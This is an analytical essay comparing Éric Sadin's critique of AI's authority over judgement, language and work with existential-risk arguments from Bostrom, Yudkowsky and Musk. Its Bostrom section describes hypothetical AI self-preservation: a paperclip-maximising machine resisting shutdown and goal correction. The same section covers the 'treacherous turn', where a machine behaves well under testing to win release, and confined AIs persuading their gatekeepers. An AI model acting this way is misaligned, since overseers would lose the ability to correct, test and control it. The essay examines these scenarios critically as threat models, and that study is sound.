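# Éric Sadin's critique of AI compared with warnings of existential risk from superintelligence

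## Two accounts of the danger of AI, up to 2017

Éric Sadin is a French philosopher and essayist who has written critically about digital technology since 2009. He holds that artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people in ordinary use, by taking over the decisions and activities in which they exercise their own judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the businessman Elon Musk and others warn instead that people may one day build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and lose control of it, perhaps fatally. Both accounts had taken shape by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

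An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined it slightly more broadly in *Existential Risks* (2002), also counting outcomes in which intelligent life from Earth survives but its potential is permanently and drastically reduced. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, so even an excellent chess computer does not qualify. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

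### From the intelligence explosion to the paperclip factory

The existential-risk argument begins with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*). Good nevertheless favoured building one, and the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival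 depends on doing so early.

Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in intelligence keeps producing further gains of a useful size. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* centres on how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. AI researchers who met at Asilomar, California, in 2009 were mostly sceptical of an explosion. They asked whether intelligence has a ceiling, and whether software can rewrite itself without breaking.

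Good also left open what the machine would do with its abilities. Bostrom took up that question in a series of papers and then in his 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. He argued there that humanity's fate would come to depend on the machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. What happened to humanity would then depend on the machine's goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine therefore need not be wise or even decent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve silly goals as well as noble ones. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument does not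 depend on it. Even if moral knowledge does motivate those who have it, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty for such knowledge, or could have some other desire strong enough to override it.

Bostrom acknowledged that the thesis is about what is possible, not how easy a given combination would be to build. To suggest what was likely, he added a separate claim that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, are easier to put into a machine than human-like values. This claim depends more heavily on how engineers work than any other step in the argument does, and he made it before they were building AI by training it on huge collections of human writing.

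Bostrom argued that some of a machine's behaviour is predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything, because very different final goals lead to the same subgoals. He called this instrumental convergence, developing an idea of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve it better if it keeps running, keeps the goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and acquires more resources. It would therefore have a reason to stay in operation even without a survival instinct.

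Bostrom's paperclip example, first published in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combines these steps. He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in the goal system and create a superintelligence that aims only to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The machine would make more paperclips if it were more intelligent, so it has reason to improve its own design, which starts Good's loop. It would make none if someone switched it off, so it has reason to prevent that. If the programmers notice their error and try to give it a better goal, it has reason to resist, because it judges the change by its current goal and the new one would result in fewer paperclips. Paperclips also take matter and energy, which people contain and need to live. In Bostrom's telling, the machine turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into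 paperclip factories.

Giving a machine a modest goal does not obviously make it safer. Bostrom considered a machine with the goal of making just 32 paperclips. If it chooses whatever action most raises its expected success, and has no better option, it can keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, because each recount slightly lowers the chance of a mistake.

In this scenario, people die because they are in the machine's way, much as ants die on a building site, and not because it hates them. The reasoning also doesn't depend on the machine being conscious, and Bostrom wrote of its inner life with the proviso "if it has one". A "goal" here is only the outcome that the machine's choices steer towards.

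### How much the argument proves

In 2014, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher restated the central chapter of Bostrom's book as an explicit argument. His version states a premise that the paperclip story takes for granted, which is that the machine is powerful enough to achieve its goal. Bostrom expects this because the first superintelligence, by being first, could gain a decisive advantage over every rival. If its goal is also arbitrary, and it seeks open-ended amounts of the resources humans depend on, it follows that the machine could have both the power and the reason to act in ways that end humanity.

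"Could" is weak support for such a conclusion, and Bostrom compensates with the size of the stakes. In one rough calculation that Khatchadourian reports, he assumes a one per cent chance of a future with trillions of digital minds. On that assumption, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a hundred billion billion would be worth more than ten billion times the lives of everyone now alive. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and they will want evidence that the probability is not tiny.

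Bostrom argued that testing a machine before releasing it could fail to reveal the danger, because of what he called the "treacherous turn". A machine with dangerous goals that understood its situation would behave well under test in order to be released, and would show its real goals only once nobody could stop it. Danaher pointed out that if a dangerous machine would also behave well, no number of reassuring tests can rule the danger out, and by the same logic a dangerous machine might already exist and be biding its time. Danaher thought a careful reasoner should still lower the estimate of danger in response to a large body of benign evidence, and could not find that qualification in Bostrom's chapter. The objection does not rule out a treacherous turn, but it does show that Bostrom's argument, as it stood in 2014, did not explain what evidence should make anyone less worried.

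Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the general difficulty of making sure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. He feared that solving it would take longer than building the machine. Locking the machine in an isolated computer might also fail, because it could persuade its keepers to release it. For this he cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from Yudkowsky. In a handful of role-plays, Yudkowsky had played the confined AI in text conversations with human gatekeepers, which provides evidence about how persuadable people are.

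Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and the community blog LessWrong in 2009. Time (2023) counts him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, made Good's speculation the institute's reason for existing. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom credited Yudkowsky on "friendliness", meaning benevolence that engineers must design into the machine's top goal. Yudkowsky also warned against reading human motives into machines. His example was an old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a giant insect would share human desires. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*,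 which Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together, covers near-future problems first and then machines more intelligent than humans.

### Musk's warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought the argument to a far larger public. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." On 24 October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk spoke "in no uncertain terms". But Musk is more tentative in the longer quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on such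 risks. He says "if I had to guess" and "probably", and is "increasingly inclined" to favour some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international.

By 15 July 2017, Musk no longer hedged his warnings. He told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) quotes him calling it "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He gave the governors no new argument, relying instead on his standing as an insider with access to the most advanced systems. His image of AI as a demon also represents Bostrom's reasoning poorly, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is not malicious.

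Musk also paid for research, pledging ten million dollars in grants for work on AI safety, and helped to build the technology. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* reported that the company claimed a billion dollars in private funding. OpenAI wrote in its founding statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Musk and his partners saw this as success, while Sadin was by then arguing that people were giving up the use of their wills.

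### Sadin's objection to technology that works

Sadin wrote about the digital systems that companies and governments were already using. In *Surveillance globale* (2009) he investigated new forms of control. He then turned from surveillance to how digital systems administer people's lives in *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013), and to the worldwide spread of Silicon Valley's economic model in *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016).

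In a June 2017 interview with the Argentine newspaper Río Negro, Sadin called the outlook behind these systems a "radical antihumanism", by which he meant an order that treats human judgement as inferior and hands its role to machines. As he describes it, Silicon Valley sees reality and the human body as deficient and in need of augmentation, and people as errors left over in an unfinished creation. It judges society only by optimisation. People always fall short of that standard because they make mistakes, so there is always a reason to hand more of their role to machines. Sadin called this logic implacable, and no human performance short of perfection could stop it.

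Sadin found the motive for developing AI in what he calls technoliberalism, an economy that seeks profit by attaching digital services to every part of life. This economy depends on knowing more and more about people's behaviour, including their feelings. His example was an Israeli company that offered to analyse strangers' emotions through a smartphone. He also pointed to public schools that signed contracts with firms such as IBM before anyone had studied the effects, and said that this turns the teacher into a platform and the pupil into a device that reacts.

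None of this requires force. Sadin spoke of a "guilty innocence" in which people treat the spread of these systems as normal and do not feel bound to defend independent judgement, free decision and common deliberation. He predicted that those capacities would be gone in less than a generation, but he gave no way to check this, and the interview contains examples but no data. His account describes a business model concretely, but he did not supply the kind of evidence needed to show that whole human faculties are dying out.

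Sadin said he objected to the course technology had taken, not to technology itself. He blamed economic power, arguing that engineers who had once worked independently and sold their patents now built to order inside companies. Jacques Ellul, an earlier French critic of technology, had argued in the 1950s that technique had become an autonomous force that no longer served human purposes. Sadin, by contrast, held in 2017 that people still directed technology's course and that engineers could refuse to build what companies ordered.

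His other sources are critics of industry and consumption, whom he discusses at length in a later book, *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), the Spanish edition of a 2025 work. Sadin traces the trouble to the Industrial Revolution, when workers who had used their own tools and skills began tending machines. Karl Marx had described the resulting alienation, but Sadin gives more credit to William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, who defended craft because it lets people develop their abilities among others who do the same. He takes from Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) the idea that advertising creates false needs and that people then submit almost willingly. The result is an unspoken bargain in which people give up some of their own powers in return for comfort.

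Sadin goes further than Morris and claims that people never recover what they give up in this way, except at the margins, through the fierce will of a few individuals or groups. He asserts this more than he shows it. But it gives his account a focus on irreversible loss, which is also what makes existential risk special for Bostrom.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also came close to Sadin's concerns when he allowed for a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people would now judge desirable but in which they had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Yet Bostrom hoped for superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly so that people could greatly enlarge their own minds or even move them into computers. In Sadin's view, that hope is an example of the problem, because it assumes that human beings are inadequate as they are.

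Existential-risk writers see danger in AI systems that depart from what people intend, and this was still the core of the extinction warnings that multiplied after 2023. Sadin, who in 2018 went on to describe AI as an authority over truth and conduct, sees danger even when a system works as intended and people welcome it. Solving the control problem would prevent the runaway paperclip factory, but it would not answer Sadin's objection, because companies would still profit and customers would still get what they asked for.

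## Sadin's 2018 argument: AI as an authority over truth and conduct

Sadin made his fullest case against AI in *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), published in Spanish in 2020 as *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*. He argues that computers, which once only stored and processed information, now also evaluate situations. In his view, people accept these evaluations as the truth and treat them as instructions, which gives the companies that supply them power over how people act.

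### From evaluation to command

In *La inteligencia artificial*, an article that the journal Nueva Sociedad took from his earlier book on Silicon Valley, Sadin (2019) describes a change in what computers do. He regards the feats that made AI famous, such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, as close to folklore because they only set machines against people in a contest. He focuses on software that far outperforms people at a specific task and can therefore take over the running of some activity. Such software interprets situations, for example by diagnosing the state of an aircraft engine or estimating whether a borrower will stay solvent for years. It also suggests what to do, such as which subcontractor a company should order from. In high-speed trading, it buys and sells securities without waiting for anyone's approval.

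To explain why an evaluation has authority, Sadin distinguishes exactness from truth. An exact statement reproduces a supposedly objective state of affairs, but people are also expected to act in line with a truth, as he told Carmona (2020) in the Argentine magazine Revista Ñ. He compares this to religious dogma, which believers must obey. On this view, the navigation app Waze does more than describe the traffic, because a driver who learns of a faster road will feel bound to take it. Sadin calls this AI's "aletheic" power, after the Greek word for truth, which he understands as the unveiling of something hidden. Data mining finds correlations that people could not have seen themselves and so can hardly dispute.

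According to Rodríguez, whose thesis includes a close reading of the book, Sadin contrasts this with the worry about "post-truth" that grew around the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Sadin thinks that worry concerns only whether facts are accurate. He finds it more serious that people are getting used to a new source of truth.

Sadin moves rather quickly from the claim that AI states truths to the claim that it commands action. He told Kukso (2020), of the newspaper La Nación, that AI's results have the value of truth insofar as people take measures because of them. If a result counts as a truth only once somebody acts on it, then AI's truths lead to action by definition. Sadin gives examples of people treating results this way but doesn't show how often they do. Díaz Rodríguez (2020), in a review of the book, calls his idea of truth very crude. The argument is stronger as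 a claim about authority, because a loan officer can defer to a credit score every day without holding any view on what truth is.

Sadin distinguishes three levels of how firmly software directs people. He called them incitative, imperative and coercive in an interview with the newspaper Página/12, which the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) republished in translation. Speaking to Kukso, he called the middle level prescriptive but gave the same example. At the incitative level, phone apps and similar devices nudge people, mostly towards buying things. L'Oréal, for example, makes a connected mirror that analyses a face and recommends a product or a rest in the mountains. At the imperative level, software picks the best candidates for a job or decides who gets a loan. The coercive level applies above all to the workplace. At Amazon, Sadin says, workers take orders from signals instead of a boss,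 while sensors constantly measure them and the system dictates their movements.

Refusal has more serious consequences at each level, even if the software is no more capable. Anyone can ignore the mirror, but a worker who ignores the signals may lose their job. At the imperative level, the evaluation goes to someone other than the person it concerns, as when a bank uses an applicant's score to deny a loan.

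### The applicant and the penguin

Cortes (2020), an interview with Sadin in the Spanish newspaper El País, opens by describing a case that he uses in the book. A woman applies for a job on her phone through a hiring platform called Pymetrics. She has to touch the screen when a red dot appears, sing a tune and spell out the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions, and she neither sees nor hears a human being. Soon afterwards she gets a notification that she is not fit for the next stage.

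According to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Pymetrics*, candidates play games for twenty minutes, and the platform assesses their "inherent cognitive and emotional make-up" rather than their CVs. It then matches them to jobs in which it predicts they will do well, based on how they tap and hesitate during the games.

It is harder to say who decides, because Pymetrics builds the test, an employer pays for it, and the software produces the result. La Nación (2021) reported on a rival system, HireVue, which searches applicants' recorded answers for keywords, such as "I" instead of "we" in a reply about teamwork. With HireVue, the employer chooses whether the software may reject people without a human check. An employer that allows this decides in advance, for all applicants, that nobody will look at individual cases.

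The woman gets a result without reasons. Sadin asks what happens if she stutters, or answers slowly because she thinks before she speaks. A human interviewer could misjudge her in the same way, but she could explain herself to that person. The law gives her more protection than Sadin's account suggests. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, people rejected by software alone can in many cases contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. To use that right, she would have to know that software alone made the decision, and then find grounds for complaint in a message that gives no reasons. Sadin told Carmona that trusting regulation is naive, because liberal democracies write their laws to support the data economy.

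The case supports his claim about conduct better than his claim about truth, since the applicant need not believe the verdict, and perhaps the employer doesn't either. According to figures from Pymetrics' website, reported by Fortune (2019), Unilever used the platform to assess more than 280,000 applications in 68 countries and cut its hiring time by 75 per cent. A company might keep a mediocre test to save that much time. Polli, the founder of Pymetrics, told Fortune that developers must build such tools to reduce bias, and that rejecting them altogether would mean losing their benefits too. This defence concerns fairness between applicants, but Sadin's complaint would apply even to a perfectly fair test, because the woman still could not discuss the judgement with anyone.

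### Politics, human self-understanding and profit

Sadin calls this development political because he thinks of politics as people making uncertain choices together, through deliberation and conflict. He told Carmona that governments hope to automate much of their dealings with citizens, along with transport, education and justice, partly because automation needs fewer staff and costs less. In a "smart city" that continuously adjusts itself to signals, residents would have little left to argue about. In a passage of the book that D'Addario (2020) quotes, Sadin says that the end of history is arriving now, with the general use of AI, and did not come in 1989 with the triumph of liberalism, as Francis Fukuyama claimed.

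That claim is too strong. A city can optimise traffic only after someone has chosen between faster journeys and quieter streets, and people can contest that choice. Sadin's own examples support a more defensible claim, that people no longer see the choice being made. Díaz Rodríguez cites Sadin's discussion of programs that estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Their apparent neutrality hides the intentions of those who commission and design them. Politics continues in such a case, but most of the people affected take no part in it.

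In the Nueva Sociedad article, Sadin also argues that AI changes how humans see themselves, through a double "repositioning". The first shift, which he calls ontological, is that people stop seeing themselves as the only beings with a faculty of judgement, because they rank a new source of truth above their own. The second, which he calls anthropological, is that a force people consider more effective replaces what they used to do with their own minds, senses and knowledge. As an illustration, he cites a remark by Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, that its cars are never tired, irritable or distracted. Sadin takes this as a judgement on human drivers. He likens AI to a superego, Freud's term for the inner authority that holds people to a standard, because its role is to make up for human failings and keep people on the right path.

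In Sadin's account, technoliberalism is the motive for giving AI this authority. A company that follows what people do from moment to moment can suggest a purchase when they are most likely to accept it. In the same article, Sadin imagines a self-driving car detecting that its passengers are tired and suggesting a pharmacy, hotel or restaurant that suits their profile. In hiring and warehouse work, the gain comes from efficiency instead, and he treats continuous optimisation as accompanying commercialisation.

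Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, retraces the history behind Sadin's argument. As Sadin tells it, the Californian counterculture of the 1960s lost its collective hopes and put them into personal computing. After the attacks of September 2001, the American security effort drew Google into collecting data on a large scale, and from 2007 the smartphone made possible an economy of apps that tailor offers to each user. This history explains why companies produce so many suggestions, but to explain why people follow them, Sadin relies on comfort and the industry's powers of seduction.

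### Objections and replies

Constantinidis (2025), in *Autorité des machines*, suggests that digital tools have authority over people's lives because people confer it on them. If so, people can presumably take it back, as a driver does by switching Waze off. Sadin partly agrees. He told Cortes that each person is responsible for deciding how much control to accept, and should stop on noticing that they are losing the power to decide. But he added that stopping is hard once people trust an app's judgement. That describes habit fairly, but habit falls well short of obedience, and Sadin overstates the authority of these systems at the incitative level. The objection is weaker at higher levels, where a job applicant can ignore Pymetrics only by giving up the job.

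Reviewers also complain that he neglects the benefits. Pizarro Contreras (2020) finds that he dwells on harms instead of weighing them against possible gains. Díaz Rodríguez wondered whether Sadin would still oppose tablets and online platforms in schools after the pandemic, and Andrada-Zurita (2023) repeated the point, adding that remote teaching had kept schools and universities going during isolation. (The two reviews share so many criticisms, including that Sadin relies too much on journalism, that they hardly count as independent.)

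Sadin's comments on the pandemic do little to support his argument. He told Cortes that medicine needed beds, space and equipment rather than automated diagnosis, but a hospital can need both. He gives a better reply in a passage of the book that Ramírez Figueroa quotes in another review, where he says these systems do not frighten people with their authority because they seem close and devoted. On this view, they acquire authority by being useful. This accounts for the benefits but doesn't weigh them against the loss of human judgement. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, anyone who wants to preserve the driver's judgement has to say how many lives it is worth, and Sadin treats the goal of zero accidents mainly as a slogan.

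Ramírez Figueroa asks whether it is bad in itself for a machine to replace human judgement, and observes that people welcome help but object to control. Sadin's answer depends on his idea of humanism, which the book, as quoted by Díaz Rodríguez, defines as favouring "the full expressiveness of each of us" in carrying out our tasks. On this view, judging well is part of a good life, and being given a correct answer does not make up for losing that activity. This is close to what Sadin later admired in William Morris's defence of craft. The argument is persuasive in the case of a doctor who has trained for twelve years to make diagnoses, an example Sadin uses himself, but much less so for someone choosing between two ring roads.

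The same difference bears on whether Sadin treats very different systems as one. Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin y la Inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, considers his observations sharp but too general, and notes that digital technology reaches rich and poor societies, and different cultures, in different ways. Sadin could reply that he distinguishes three levels and insists that AI imitates only some human abilities and works on specific tasks. He holds that the systems share a way of reasoning, which ranks options by how well they serve a measurable purpose, and he may well be right. But he also speaks of passing from the incitative stage to the imperative one, as if phone apps prepared the way for warehouse sensors. He does not show that one grows out of the other, and managers had power over staff long before smartphones existed.

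Sadin's remedies count against Andrada-Zurita's reading that he thinks AI leads inevitably to radical antihumanism. He asks people to gather testimony from the workplaces, schools and hospitals that use these systems, and to refuse devices that offend their dignity. Pizarro Contreras finds the ethics behind this too abstract, and Díaz Rodríguez remarks that Sadin criticizes individualism but ends up with individualist solutions. This is a problem for the job applicant, who would lose a great deal by refusing alone, while the employer would lose almost nothing. According to Díaz Rodríguez, Sadin does at one point call for legislation to ban such devices. But if lawmakers serve the data economy as faithfully as he says, they will not pass a ban. If they could pass one, the existing right to contest an automated decision deserves more attention than he gives it.

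## After ChatGPT: Sadin on the surrender of language, work and judgement

Sadin's 2018 book was about systems that evaluate a situation and indicate what to do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes text, on 30 November 2022, Sadin decided that something far larger had begun. In *Éric Sadin* (2026), an interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil, he recalls sleeping unusually badly that night. He calls the event AI's "intellectual and creative turn", because people could now hand over tasks that had always required their own intellect and imagination. Since then he has mainly criticised generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code on request. He made the case against it in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves", October 2025).

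Sadin distinguishes generative AI from the tools to which people have long delegated tasks. Until about the 1950s, he told Perfil, technology mostly worked as a prosthesis, letting people lift heavier loads and travel faster without denying what they are. He makes an exception for the factory machines of the Industrial Revolution. Generative AI takes over speech. Sadin regards speaking in one's own name as the condition of thinking and of being free, so he considers its loss unlike any other.

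In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a review of the book in À contretemps, Sébastien Navarro writes that Sadin has changed his position. In 2018 Sadin denied that AI was an "anthropological rupture" and said it was ending politics, whereas he now writes that a redefinition of the human is under way. This contrast is slightly overstated, since Sadin's 2019 article in Nueva Sociedad already described an anthropological shift. But that article was mainly about judgement, and the new book adds language and image-making.

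### The nightingales

Sadin opens the book with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, then compete with one another and develop voices of their own. One morning a few of them announce a device that will produce songs on request, like those nightingales have always composed, and spare everyone the practice. Nearly all the birds adopt it at once. They say it will free their time for other activities, but nobody ever learns what these are. Sadin's moral is that talent, pleasure and the esteem of others won't keep a creature practising once a device can produce the song for it.

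He traces this readiness to utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that whatever brings the greatest benefit to the most people is best. He says it hardened over two centuries into a habit of asking only whether something is practical. It is odd to blame Mill, who ranked the use of the higher faculties above mere contentment, much as Sadin does, but the habit itself is real enough.

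Ramón Besonías, a teacher and blogger, thinks the fable gets people wrong. *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* (Besonías, 2026) describes humans as restless animals who will use a freed mind for something else, as they did after the hand axe and the wheel. Besonías also complains that Sadin forgets what technical progress did for health, food and working conditions. Without it, a Sadin from a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine. This is a fair criticism of Sadin's history, but it is weaker as an argument about the present. Machines that took over digging left people free to think and write, and it is harder to say what people will turn to if machines also take over much of the thinking and writing.

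### A language of probable words

Sadin calls machine-written text the *thanatologos*, from the Greek for death and speech, partly because of how it is produced. He told Libération (2025) that the system selects the word that has most often followed the previous one in past usage, so it tends to repeat what people have already said. People instead work by association, each connecting ideas differently, and nobody knows quite what they will say a moment from now. Sadin fears that the machine's standardised language will surround people until their thinking becomes uniform too.

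His description fits the word suggestions on a phone better than it fits ChatGPT. In an interview with Sarchman (2024), his example was WhatsApp, which suggests "evening" or "afternoon" to someone who has typed "I'll see you this". A large language model uses the whole of the preceding text to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. That text may be a sequence of thousands of words that nobody has written before, so the model has no past frequencies to look up and must generalise from patterns it learned in training. The software then usually picks at random among the likely candidates. Companies also train their models further to give answers that people prefer or that prove correct. A probabilistic system can therefore produce a sentence that is new and unpredictable.

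It can also produce new knowledge. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). The model could not have copied its answer, because mathematicians had failed to find one for eighty years. In *Et l'IA créa* (Doan, 2026), Raphaël Doan, a French civil servant who has written a book with the help of AI, accepts that models learn statistically from existing data, but denies that this makes them mere "frozen knowledge".

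Sadin's claim holds up better for everyday prose. A mathematician can check proofs and discard those that fail, but there is no such check for a condolence letter. If millions of people ask the same few systems to write one, the letters may well come to sound alike. Only a comparison of many texts could show how far this has gone. Sadin's main objection, that someone who lets a machine write the letter hasn't spoken in their own name, applies however original the wording is. A more inventive machine also makes people more tempted to let it write for them.

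Sadin also thinks AI-generated language serves a business model he calls "linguistic capitalism". As he explained to Libération, companies sell subscriptions to machines that speak in people's place. They also gain a continuous, intimate link with each user, because the system can interpret how someone writes and choose the words most likely to persuade them, chiefly to buy something. This extends his earlier account of technoliberalism from companies tracking what people do to companies answering what they say. Some users already treat chatbots as psychological coaches, and Sadin says a few such relationships have led to suicide.

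The commercial part of this is plausible, but it conflates two ways of making money. A company funded by subscriptions has to keep its users, which it can do by flattering them or by being useful, but it doesn't gain directly when they buy a pair of shoes, as a company funded by advertising does. Sadin's worry about hidden persuasion applies most clearly to companies funded by advertising, while dependence is a danger with both.

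### Pictures that anyone can order

Sadin told Libération that a society rests on shared reference points as well as shared principles, and that people will soon be unable to tell where an image came from or what kind of image it is, a condition he calls "generalised indistinction". Anyone can now generate a picture of what they wish were true. His example is the video that showed Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu in a Gaza rebuilt as a "new Riviera". Few viewers would have mistaken it for a news report, but Sadin's point doesn't require them to be fooled, because he thinks such images make any whim thinkable.

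In a passage that À contretemps quotes, he goes further and predicts that "true" and "false" will become obsolete as categories. His interviewer in 2024 raised a good counter-example. Several media outlets had refused to run a doctored photograph of Kate Middleton, the Princess of Wales. Sadin replied that what mattered was that people were discussing it at all, and that within two years anyone who showed a photograph would be asked whether they believed it. But people who ask that question still care about the difference between true and false. The case suggests that they will rely less on the picture itself and more on whoever vouches for it. That is a real loss for anyone without a trusted institution behind them, such as a person whose neighbour circulates a fake image of them, an example Sadin gave Sarchman.

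### What happens to learning

The fable of the nightingales is mainly about learning, and Sadin sees it coming true in schools. By October 2025 he was describing teachers who no longer understood the point of their work and many pupils who had given up writing. He considers writing part of how people learn to think. Fernández Irusta (2026) reported in *Éric Sadin* that a year later, in Buenos Aires, Sadin accused adults of abandoning their children to generative AI.

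Research supports the mechanism in Sadin's argument more than the scale of the disaster he predicts. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Sadin's fable includes only a machine that sings in the nightingales' place, and leaves out one that corrects their scales.

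So Sadin has good reason to worry about pupils who hand in generated essays. But the review does not show that a generation has stopped writing, or that the damage would be permanent, which is the claim that matters most to him. Besonías reports some contrary evidence from his own classroom, where teenagers who were staring at their phones a few hours earlier get to work once they have a motive and a teacher's guidance. One teacher's impression doesn't prove much, and nor do Sadin's reports of chaos, but both are compatible with the review. The effect on pupils may depend a good deal on whether a teacher is there.

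### What happens to service jobs

The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" to describe how new technology eliminates some trades and creates others. Sadin thinks this process has stopped working. People who lost jobs in farming and industry could move into services, where most work uses intellectual and creative abilities that machines lacked. Machines now do more and more of that work, and Sadin sees no other sector for people to move to. He told Libération that services provide over 70 per cent of the world's jobs, but the share is closer to half. His earlier claim, in 2024, that they provide more than two thirds of jobs in industrialised countries is safer.

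The expected collapse had not reached the American labour market by late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Sadin spoke in 2025 of jobs disappearing by the hundred thousand, and the count is just high enough to support him, but losses of that size are small relative to total employment.

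The count is a rough guide because it depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may leave posts unfilled, which doesn't count as a layoff, and hiring had stalled by November. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Sadin also lists graphic designers among the threatened trades, along with literary translators, dubbing actors, photographers and composers. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. So AI still creates work, at least while the building lasts, but translators can't easily move into construction.

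Sadin is describing what he expects to happen, so figures from 2026 can't refute him, but they do count against his certainty that the old pattern is over. He also complains about the quality of work, which unemployment statistics don't measure. For example, a translator who now spends the day correcting a machine's draft still has a job, but no longer does the part of it that took years to learn.

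Navarro describes a case like this from his own village. A council worker who maintained its green spaces was looking forward to designing the educational signs for a new arboretum, but his superior told him to drop it because AI would do it faster and much better. The change will not appear in employment figures. The case also fits badly with the nightingales, who preferred to give up singing, because the worker wanted to design the signs and his superior stopped him.

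### Anhumanity and the people responsible for it

Sadin calls the result "anhumanity", a condition in which humans intervene less and less in the course of events. Some systems organise what happens, others take over people's basic faculties, and he expects humanoid robots run by generative AI to do many daily chores. He asks what role would then remain for humans on Earth. In the book he calls the force behind this "total power", because people will have let it in everywhere and it will shape their actions, thoughts and relationships. Existential-risk writers also fear that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, but in Sadin's account this can happen without any machine resisting humans.

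He told Libération that he holds four groups responsible. Technology firms develop the systems for profit. Politicians support them because they imagine that digital innovation is the bright future of capitalism. Companies and public bodies use them to cut costs, and billions of people use them because they find them convenient and entertaining. These groups can bring about anhumanity without wanting it.

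This is why he rejects the fashionable label "technofascism". Fascism, he says, is a century old and means an authoritarian state that imposes a single order, which has nothing to do with a coalition of interests that includes most of the public. He considers it childish to blame the villains of the technology industry. His publisher, L'échappée, was less careful in its announcement of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), where it blames the views of engineers and the limitless ambition of the tech "empire".

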